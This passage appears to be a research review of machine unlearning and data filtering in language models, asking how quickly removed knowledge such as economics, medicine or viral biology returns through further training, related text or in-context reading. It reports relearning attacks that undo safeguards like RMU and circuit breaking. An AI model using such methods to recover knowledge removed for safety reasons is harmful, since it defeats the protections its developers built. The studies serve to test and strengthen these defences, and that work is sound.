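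The model was less reliable on more complex patterns. It could often write down a simple function such as x + 14 from separate pairs of inputs and outputs, but it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, it did better than the baseline but still poorly.

The experiment made the task easier than it would be in ordinary training, where relevant hints are scattered among billions of irrelevant sentences. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and current models are far more capable than either. Hints could also reveal conventions that a model couldn't work out by reasoning alone. For example, if enough novels mention British accountants being exhausted at the end of January, a model might infer roughly when tax returns are due.

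### Which economic knowledge would come back?

Any answer for economics has to be inferred from work on family trees, invented people and algorithms. A model should be able to work out a missing fact when a short chain of retained facts leads to it, such as who controls a subsidiary or in which country a firm pays most of its tax. It is much less likely to recover the price of a takeover or the founding date of a regulator, unless some other retained fact reveals it. A model that had really lost all economic facts would have few such chains left to follow.

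A model should be able to work out many general rules again, at least if it is strong and can reason in writing. It could work out that lenders must be paid before shareholders, because otherwise the shareholders could empty the company and nobody would lend to it. It could infer from physics that an electricity grid needs power stations on standby, and from human motives that somebody must pay them. It could not infer how much standby capacity Texas has, or that the grid operator there is called ERCOT. Less obvious rules may stay lost. The principle of comparative advantage, by which a country can gain from importing goods that it could make more cheaply itself, takes only a few lines of arithmetic, yet economists did not set it out until the early nineteenth century.

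The assumptions in everyday language are the hardest to predict. A model that understood friendship and reputation might work out that people who break promises lose partners, and so arrive at something like the concept of debt. But societies have organised lending, gifts and ownership in many ways, and the model could not work out by reasoning alone which of these arrangements the writer of an ordinary English story takes for granted.

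An exam could help distinguish reasoning from remembering by mixing rules a model could derive with conventions it could not. A model that explains why lenders are paid first but guesses at filing deadlines is probably reasoning. If it also knows the deadlines, the removal has failed or the training text contained hints.

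## How quickly does unlearned knowledge return?

Models can also regain unlearned knowledge through further training, often on very little text. In one set of experiments, training on a few hundred exam questions restored most of the suppressed knowledge, although none of those questions contained the recovered answers.

### Training on some facts and testing others

If a model retrains on the same facts it unlearned, fast recovery may only mean that they are quick to learn. Deeb and Roger avoid this ambiguity by testing it on other removed facts. In detail, they:

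1. Choose facts that the model knows and that give no clues to one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
2. Divide them at random into five equal parts and unlearn all five.
3. Train the unlearned model on four of the parts (628 questions) and test it on the fifth (157 questions).
4. Give the original model the same training and test, and calculate

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy ÷ original model's accuracy.

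The correct answer to a four-option question carries two bits of information, so 157 answers carry 314 bits. If the training questions reveal nothing about the test questions, those bits can come only from the weights.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B after unlearning by RMU, training in reverse, or training on wrong answers. They considered only models whose score on retained questions had fallen by 5% or less. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The training text was about 50,000 tokens long, or roughly 80 tokens per question, and they trained the model on it up to six times. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that the model scored 25% on the retained questions, it recovered much of its knowledge of dates. In a post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger calls current methods "much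 closer to refusal training than to information removal".

The results were different for the birthdays of invented people, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high after RMU but fell below 35% with the other two methods. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so the model recovered almost none of the birthdays after those two methods. Unlearning can therefore remove some facts from the weights, but experiments on invented facts may make it look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

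A low recovery rate also does not prove that the knowledge was removed. If a model hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tested a version of this by making a model hide some people's birthdays while still answering questions about others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, but they are unsure whether this result applies to hiding that arises naturally.

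### Why a little training goes a long way

One explanation is that unlearning adds a single mechanism that suppresses all the unwanted facts, so training on any of them switches it off for the rest. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call this mechanism a shared inhibitor in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They tested the idea by dividing the forget set into parts A, B and C and unlearning them in stages. The model first unlearned A while keeping B and C, then A and B while keeping C, and finally all three. This should create a separate inhibitor for A that stays in place when the model is later trained on C.

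The staged version of RMU limited relearning in only one direction. On Zephyr-7B, training on C raised the score on A to 43% after ordinary RMU, but after the staged version the score stayed at 26%, about chance. Training on A after the staged version still raised the score on C to 50%. In a much simpler experiment, where a small model classified points on a plane, knowledge returned more readily when the groups of points overlapped. If the same holds for language models, knowledge of entangled subjects would be especially likely to return quickly.

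Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look at which changes to the activations further training reverses. Activations vary a lot along a few directions that many texts share, and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly moves activations along the shared directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that movement. Using a linear approximation, they estimate that

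share reversed after T steps ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction and c is a constant. If training reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it should reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore changed RMU to act on the minor directions. They also tried it with an existing technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes the dominant directions from each training update. The table shows the results for dates of events. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 68.4% on these dates and 65.1% on MMLU.

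| Method | After unlearning | After training on other dates | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| RMU on minor directions | 30.8 | 54.9 | 52.0 |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 | 57.1 |
| RMU on minor directions, with CIR | 31.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. The combination almost stopped the dates from returning, though the model still lost about eight points on MMLU. A different base method with the same two additions kept MMLU at 63.8, and the dates recovered only from 25.9% to 30.9%. Unlearned knowledge therefore does not always return quickly. But the minor directions carry information specific to individual texts, so the new method may be hiding facts one by one, which Deeb and Roger's test could miss. Tests that retrain on exam questions may also underestimate recovery. Qian and colleagues found that after ordinary RMU,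 models recovered about five points more when trained on running text than on exam questions.

### Does related text bring more back?

Further training can restore some forgotten facts even if the training text contains none of them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with lists of common first names. The researchers trained a model to memorise the lists, some of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark" several times, and then made it unlearn them. They then trained it on the same lists cut off after "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed. Finally, they gave it 100 new lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often it continued with "Mark".

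A model that had strongly associated two names could recover one by relearning the other. With seven repetitions of the pair in the original lists, the success rate was 8% after 7 training steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With three repetitions, the rate reached only 23%, and with one it stayed at zero.

Hu, Fu and colleagues also varied the retraining text. English lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, and lists of women's names restored it 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it 9% of the time, as did gibberish. They conclude that more closely related text restores more. Yet the Japanese text did no better than gibberish despite containing "Anthony", while the lists of women's names, which shared both a form and a subject with the forgotten text, did better without it.

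Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison in a benchmark called BLUR, using models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels, hazardous science or facts about famous people. They retrained each model on closely related text, less related text, and "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin-like filler, excluding answers to the test questions. The table gives the percentage of the original model's answer that reappeared in the right order, averaged over three unlearning methods.

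| Removed subject | Before retraining | Closely related text | Less related text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 25 | 47 | 35 | 29 |
| Hazardous science | 14 | 28 | 20 | 18 |
| Famous people | 20 | 29 | 28 | 17 |

Closely related text restored the most on average for every subject, but the advantage was tiny for famous people. For them, the less related text, about car brands, restored nearly as much as text about films and celebrities. Filler helped slightly for two subjects and made the answers about famous people worse. The measure also counts common words, so a higher score does not always mean that a missing fact has returned.

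### Subject or sentence form?

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences used for retraining matters more than their subject. They point out that BLUR's comparison was uneven because it trained on each text once, so longer texts produced more updates to the model. When they gave every text the same number of updates and took the best score during training, closely related text lost most of its advantage. Taking the best of several noisy scores could hide a real difference, so this result alone does not rule out an effect of subject.

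Their main experiment separates the two explanations more directly. They started with a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. They then compared two kinds of retraining text:

- Same subject, different form: other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where one of them was born.
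- Same form, different subject: questions asking for the full names of authors the model was meant to remember.

To measure similarity of form, they counted the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence).

Turning "Who owns Ford?" into "Who owns Fiat?" replaces three of its 14 characters, so the similarity between the two questions is 0.79. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the same-form text and 0.23 for the same-subject text.

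After unlearning by gradient ascent, 23 steps of retraining on the same-form text restored 80% of the target names, and the figure was 70% after 47 steps. Retraining on the same-subject text restored none at either point, even though that text often contained the missing names. A model that had never learned about the ten authors produced none of the names after the same training on either text, so the recovered names must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

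This probably happened because unlearning had suppressed the standard opening of the answer, "The full name of the author is", more than the name that followed. Text with the same wording restored the opening, and the name returned too. When the group rewrote the questions in varied forms before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 steps of unlearning. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that paraphrases make unlearning more selective.

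This is strong evidence that form has an effect, but the facts were invented, repetitive and added by fine-tuning. An experiment on real knowledge of the Harry Potter novels gave a similar result. Trivia questions about other fictional worlds restored more of the unlearned knowledge than passages about Harry Potter did, even though those passages contained the answers to five of the ten test questions.

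The evidence from scientific prose is less clear. Yoon and colleagues took paragraphs about an enzyme and replaced the key terms with unrelated words, such as "kayaks". About 24 steps of training on the altered paragraphs almost fully restored the forgotten information. They take this as further evidence that sentence form drives relearning, but the altered text still named the enzyme and contained several biological words, so it also kept part of the original subject.

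Deeb and Roger's results partly fit the sentence-form explanation, since their training and test questions had the same format but covered different facts. However, they had unlearned the facts as ordinary prose, so similarity to the unlearned sentences cannot be the whole explanation. Form and subject may both matter because either can make new text use the parts of the model that unlearning changed. Yoon and colleagues' measurements support this, since the same-form text produced activations and training updates much closer to those of the forgotten questions. Form seems to matter more for short facts in standard wording, but the balance could differ for general rules, which writers express in many ways.

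### What ordinary training could do to economic knowledge

None of these studies measured how quickly knowledge of economics or law returns. The closest is Deeb and Roger's experiment on MMLU, which Yoon and colleagues describe as unlearning business and then recovering it by training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. But the published recovery figure is an average over two randomly chosen groups of subjects, with no separate result for business. Qian and colleagues also included business among the subjects to forget, but kept law and the social sciences. MMLU classes economics as a social science, so it was presumably kept too.

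Indirect evidence suggests that unlearned economics would return quickly. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the accuracy that Zephyr-7B lost when Li and colleagues used RMU to remove its biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Li and colleagues also used RMU on Zephyr-7B to unlearn economics and law, so the low exam scores that resulted probably reflect, at least in part, knowledge that was hidden rather than removed.

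Hu, Kale and colleagues warn that ordinary changes to a model after unlearning can accidentally restore the removed knowledge. Developers can usually keep virology out of later training, but economics is much harder to keep out because customer-service conversations mention refunds, invoices and delivery charges, and school stories mention lunch money.

Both explanations predict a problem for economic knowledge, because text on related subjects is almost everywhere and text with a similar form need not be about economics. "Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016" has the same form as "Hillary climbed Everest in 1953", so fine-tuning on text about mountaineering might help restore knowledge of forgotten takeovers. We can't predict how much would return by extrapolating from these small experiments. In one of Hu, Fu and colleagues' experiments, recovery declined after about 40 training steps.

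The concern is clearest for particular facts, because later text could restore a model's knowledge of a takeover without mentioning it. Roger thinks developers could remove the knowledge behind most skills, such as the patterns needed to write certain kinds of program, in the same way as facts. But Deeb and Roger's test does not work for skills or connected rules, so if a model's knowledge of debt returned after training on stories, a developer might not be able to tell whether that knowledge had remained in the model or been learned again.

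For takeovers, an experiment could separate the effects of subject and form. After a model had unlearned several hundred of them, the experimenter would retrain separate copies on four kinds of text:

| | Same form as the forgotten facts | Different form |
|---|---|---|
| About takeovers | Amazon bought Whole Foods in 2017. | Shareholders often vote before a takeover goes ahead. |
| About something else | Hillary climbed Everest in 1953. | Owls hunt mostly at night. |

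Each copy would get the same number of training steps and answer questions only about takeovers missing from its new text. If form matters more, sentences like the one about Everest should restore knowledge of more takeovers than sentences like the one about shareholders. The experimenter would also need to train a model that had never learned about the takeovers on the four texts, to check that none of them revealed the answers.

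## Is filtered knowledge quicker to learn when it is close to what the model kept?

If somebody later trains a filtered model on economics, it has to learn the subject from the new text, but it can use everything else it has learned. A model trained on thousands of novels about inheritance and gambling debts might learn how a mortgage works from a few pages. It might also already predict most sentences about mortgages fairly well, and so have little left to learn. Either advantage could make economics faster to relearn than a subject like organic chemistry, and most experiments measure the two together.

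### Less to learn, or more learned per token

If L(T) is the altered model's loss on the removed subject after T tokens of further training text, tokens to parity is the smallest T for which

L(T) ≤ the unaltered model's loss.

If the loss fell at a steady rate, this would be

tokens to parity = starting gap in loss ÷ fall in loss per token.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Removed subject | Starting gap | Fall per million tokens | Tokens to parity |
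|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 million |
| Crystals | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 million |
| Taxes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 million |

The model needs the same amount of text to catch up on pensions as on crystals. It starts close to parity on pensions but learns little from each token, while on crystals it starts five times as far behind and learns five times as fast. It catches up on taxes sooner than on crystals only because it has less to learn, and sooner than on pensions only because it learns more from each token. Real learning curves also flatten, so the rate depends on how far along the curve the model already is.

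The method in *DETER* trains a model in reverse on medical documents at intervals during pretraining, to make medicine harder to learn later. A side experiment compared a version in which the reversed steps shared their running averages of past updates with normal training and one in which they had their own. In a model with 113 million parameters, sharing the averages raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99, while keeping them separate raised it by only 0.47. Yet both versions needed about 1.6 times as many tokens to reach parity as a model with filtering alone. Nearly all the extra loss from sharing disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

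### How much text filtered models needed

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on papers related to biological weapons. Each run went through the papers twice, covering 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps, which was more steps than in any of the earlier language-model studies they compared their work with. The filtered models resisted relearning better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. This was measured by answers to test questions, so the result doesn't translate directly into the number of tokens needed to reach parity on loss.

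Retraining the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology did not change the filtered models' scores on the removed subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the safeguards added after pretraining. This fits the idea that a filtered model has nothing to recover. The same test would be hard to run for economics, because a general sample of Wikipedia contains plenty about companies, taxes and elections.

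Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens each model needed to reach parity in loss on medical papers, using the learning rate that got it there fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had unlearned medicine with RMU. A model trained with those tokens masked needed 3 times as many, and one trained with medical documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as many. The unlearned model started with a much higher loss than any of the filtered ones, but its loss dropped steeply almost at once, as one would expect if the knowledge had only been hidden.

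The spread from 1.5 to 13 is a problem when using a filtered model to judge whether unlearning worked. The unlearned model seems to have lost most of its medical knowledge when compared with the document-filtered model, but little when compared with the token-removal model. The document filter left short medical passages in the documents it kept, so the document-filtered model had already learned some medicine. An economics filter would probably leave many more passages about economics.

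The main experiments in *DETER* used educational web text with the most medical documents removed, which made up a fifth of the tokens. The suppressed models also took one reversed step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. The table gives the tokens to parity on medical papers, in millions. Token filtering here means the removal version, without suppression.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
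|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression raised the number of tokens needed for relearning 20-fold over filtering alone, to 2.09 million, which is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. RMU added little, and the comparison differs from Rathi and Radford's because the model had already been trained without the medical documents. Suppression looks weaker when tested on medical questions than on papers. By the end of the longest runs, at about 16 million tokens, the suppressed models answered the questions at least as well as the token-filtered ones.

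O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood about 3,000 times as much text as the document-filtered model in the last row needed to catch up. Their models were nearly seven times larger and had lost a different subject, but the choice of test probably matters more. The ordinary models in *DETER* learned their medicine from web pages and had presumably been trained on few journal articles. A filtered model could therefore match them on medical papers partly by learning how journal articles are worded, without learning as much medicine. Measuring parity on central bank reports would create the same problem for economics.

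### Larger models and larger gaps

The clearest separation of the size of the gap from the speed of learning comes from protein language models, which predict hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence much as language models predict words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained these models with and without viral proteins, using 8 million to 3 billion parameters and about 315 billion tokens for each model. They then trained the filtered models on the missing viral sequences.

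Larger models needed more tokens to recover, although the researchers had expected them to need fewer. They improved more with each step but started further behind, because an ordinary large model learns more about viruses than an ordinary small one. The larger gap outweighed the faster learning. The increase in tokens is clear up to 650 million parameters. Above that size, only the increase in compute is clear, from 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) at 650 million parameters to between 14 and 24 at 3 billion. The larger model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, so the ranges for the number of tokens overlap.

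Models of every size regained their general performance on viral proteins within 1.4 billion tokens, and the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs would cost about $50.

Filtered models relearned some groups of viruses much faster than others. Filtering hurt performance most on a group of human viruses made up mostly of retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Yet the 650-million-parameter filtered model had caught up on that group by the first check, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs. It needed at least 4.1 exaFLOPs to catch up on viruses that infect bacteria and on unclassified viruses, where the gap was smaller. Retroviruses may be so similar to one another that a model can learn most of what it needs from a few sequences. If economics behaved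 the same way, a large drop in the model's economics exam score after filtering would be a poor guide to how quickly it could relearn the subject.

The studies disagree about how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller fraction of their pretraining compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger fraction of their pretraining tokens. This is partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, which increased the denominator, whereas the protein models all got the same amount. But that can't fully explain the disagreement, because in *DETER* the absolute amount that document-filtered models needed also fell slightly with size. The remaining difference probably depends partly on how much the ordinary model learns about the removed subject and how closely the test resembles the text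 it learned from.

### Stories, science papers and Lisp

None of these experiments compared a subject close to the kept text with a distant one. The nearest case is Roland and colleagues' experiment with children's stories, where stories on the removed topics used the same simple language as the rest. A model trained without the four removed topics had a compute ratio of 0.64 on deadlines, 0.69 on aliens, 0.84 on "cultures" and 0.90 on "eras". The model therefore had very little left to learn about some topics before retraining began.

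To see how much more their filtered models would learn, the group retrained them for 75 steps on 128 excerpts from each missing topic, about 33,000 tokens per topic. The average compute ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.87, closing about two fifths of the gap to an ordinary model. The group also retrained 800-million-parameter models on about 0.5 million tokens from each missing specialist subject, going over the same text up to 200 times. The average ratio for these models rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, closing about a tenth of the gap.

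The story model had only 26 million parameters, and size has a large effect, so we can't conclude that the stories came back faster because they were closer to the kept text. The next table shows the effect of size. It lists filtered models' average compute ratios on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, before and after retraining on the same 0.5 million tokens per subject.

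| Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 100 million | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 |

After retraining, the smallest filtered model overtook an ordinary one, while the largest hardly improved. Larger ordinary models had trained on more text overall, including more on these subjects. The retraining sample was therefore about a fifth of the smallest ordinary model's training text on each subject, but only about a five-hundredth of the largest's. At 50 million parameters, models recovered the specialist subjects more completely than the stories, but from much more text. Comparing the two therefore can't reliably show whether filtered knowledge is quicker to learn when it is close to what the model kept.

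These ratios compare each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the larger models are still better than the smaller ones at the filtered subjects.

A model learns much more about some specialist subjects than others from the kept text. Roland and colleagues trained a model without any of these subjects and then gave it a small add-on trained on virology. Its ratios were 0.72 on cybersecurity, 0.60 on nuclear physics and 0.10 on Lisp. Lisp did worst even though the kept text contained 2.4 billion tokens of code in other programming languages. Its many nested brackets make Lisp code look quite unlike code in most of those languages, so closeness for a model evidently depends on more than subject. Economics may be closer to ordinary prose than its status as a separate academic subject suggests.

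Roland and colleagues give the ratios after retraining as averages over the missing subjects, so we can't tell from them whether cybersecurity caught up faster than Lisp, which would be the most useful comparison here.

### Does kept knowledge make each token teach more?

There is some evidence that earlier training speeds up later learning. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, training a model on abstract data first cut the amount of web text it needed by almost half. But the abstract data taught only general skills, which a model would keep whether the filter had removed economics or chemistry, so those skills would not make economics quicker to relearn than chemistry.

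Maiwald and colleagues came closer to testing related knowledge with their protein models. They trained their largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's performance before this training. But the same training improved the unfiltered model too, and most of the difference between the two remained. The filtered model had got better at the task but still lacked much of the knowledge about viruses that it had missed. Similarly, a model with no economics might score higher on an economics exam after a course in accounting, simply because it had learned to handle exam questions about money.

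Retraining on one family of viruses also did little to speed relearning of related families. When the group left retroviruses out of the retraining text, the filtered models needed about the same amount of retraining to regain their performance on the other families. But viral families are separate bodies of data with few shared rules, so this result may apply better to particular facts about firms than to the principles of finance.

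A model with little left to learn may still learn it slowly. Roland and colleagues' filtered model with half of its labels missing had a ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, and the ratio was still 0.85 after retraining on another 0.5 million tokens per subject. The model had already read far more than that on each subject, so the extra text added almost nothing. The same could happen with economics if leftover passages taught a filtered model the easy parts of the subject. The model would start close to parity but need a lot of text to learn the rest, such as how a currency swap works.

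Kept knowledge seems most likely to help with rules that build on it. A reader who knows that home buyers borrow can learn a general rule from "The bank raised its rates, so fewer people bought houses", while a reader who has never heard of mortgages learns only that the two events go together. A thorough filter removes both the rule and the knowledge that makes it easy to learn, so the first pages of economics might teach a filtered model less than later ones. A leaky filter would leave the knowledge of borrowing in place, and the model might then relearn the rule from a few examples. Rathi and Radford raise the similar possibility that very capable models might learn a filtered subject from a handful of passages that the filter misses.

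### Reading in context

A model can also use a missing fact without learning it if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did badly because that method disrupts how a model processes the whole subject. Training on the subject and then supplying the abstract defeated every safeguard they tested.

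Reading a passage in context does not change the model's weights, so the model can no longer use the information once the passage is gone. In-context reading still matters in practice, because a model with a search tool can fetch a page on bankruptcy law in the middle of a task.

The biology test may overstate how well this would work for economics, because its questions were designed so that the abstract contained the answer. Suppose a prompt includes a loan agreement stating that "the borrower shall be in default upon failure to make any scheduled payment". A filtered model could use this to identify when the borrower is in default. Advising the borrower would also require knowing that they could lose their house by defaulting, and that most lenders would rather renegotiate than repossess. Someone could add this information to the prompt, but only if they noticed that it was missing.

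### Testing it on economics

All of these results come from medicine, biology, children's stories and a few technical subjects. None of the experiments removed economic knowledge and measured how fast it came back. A direct test would compare economics with a more distant subject of the same size:

1. Take a large training collection and find equal amounts of text about economics and about a subject with little connection to ordinary life, such as organic chemistry. About 3% of the collection for each would do.
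2. Train one model on everything, one without the economics and one without the chemistry, all of the same size and with several runs of each.
3. Keep other textbooks and papers in the training text, so that neither filtered model has to learn what a textbook looks like.
4. Retrain each filtered model on its missing subject, at the learning rate that works best for it, and record its loss on unseen text every few thousand tokens.
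5. At each point, calculate the share of the starting gap that it has closed:

share closed = (starting loss − current loss) ÷ (starting loss − unaltered model's loss).

A model trained without economics would probably start nearer to parity than one trained without chemistry, so it might reach parity first without learning any faster. To test whether it also learns more from each token, the experimenter could retrain the model without chemistry until its compute ratio on chemistry matched the other model's starting ratio on economics, then compare the curves from there. If the model without economics then improved faster, a smaller gap could not be the explanation.

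One doubt would remain, because economics may simply be an easier subject than chemistry. A second pair of models would deal with this by learning the same subject from different starting points:

| Removed before training | Then learns |
|---|---|
| Economics, plus accounting, management and business news | Economics |
| Economics, plus the same amount of text on geology and astronomy | Economics |

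Both models would train on the same economics pages in the same order, but only the second would already have knowledge of how firms keep their books. The first model would start further behind, so the comparison again has to begin from equal compute ratios. If the second model then improved more per page, its related knowledge would be the likely reason.

Loss alone would not clearly show whether the model had learned particular facts or general rules. The retraining text should therefore include some takeovers of invented companies, which the model could not have learned about from any passage left after filtering, and the experiment should test the model on these separately. A model that doesn't know what a takeover is might need to read about one many more times before it could say who owns what. The experiment should test rules with cases that the retraining text doesn't cover, such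 as a shortage of a metal it never mentions. It could not cover the assumptions in everyday language, because no known filter removes them.

Date-limited models would allow a cheaper first test for particular facts. An experimenter could take a model whose training text ends in 2013, retrain it on news from 2014, and compare how many articles it needs to learn that year's takeovers and football results. The takeovers and results should appear equally often and in equally plain sentences. The events would be new to the model, but it would already know how business and football work, so the test would measure how quickly it learns new facts in a familiar subject, not how quickly it learns the subject itself.
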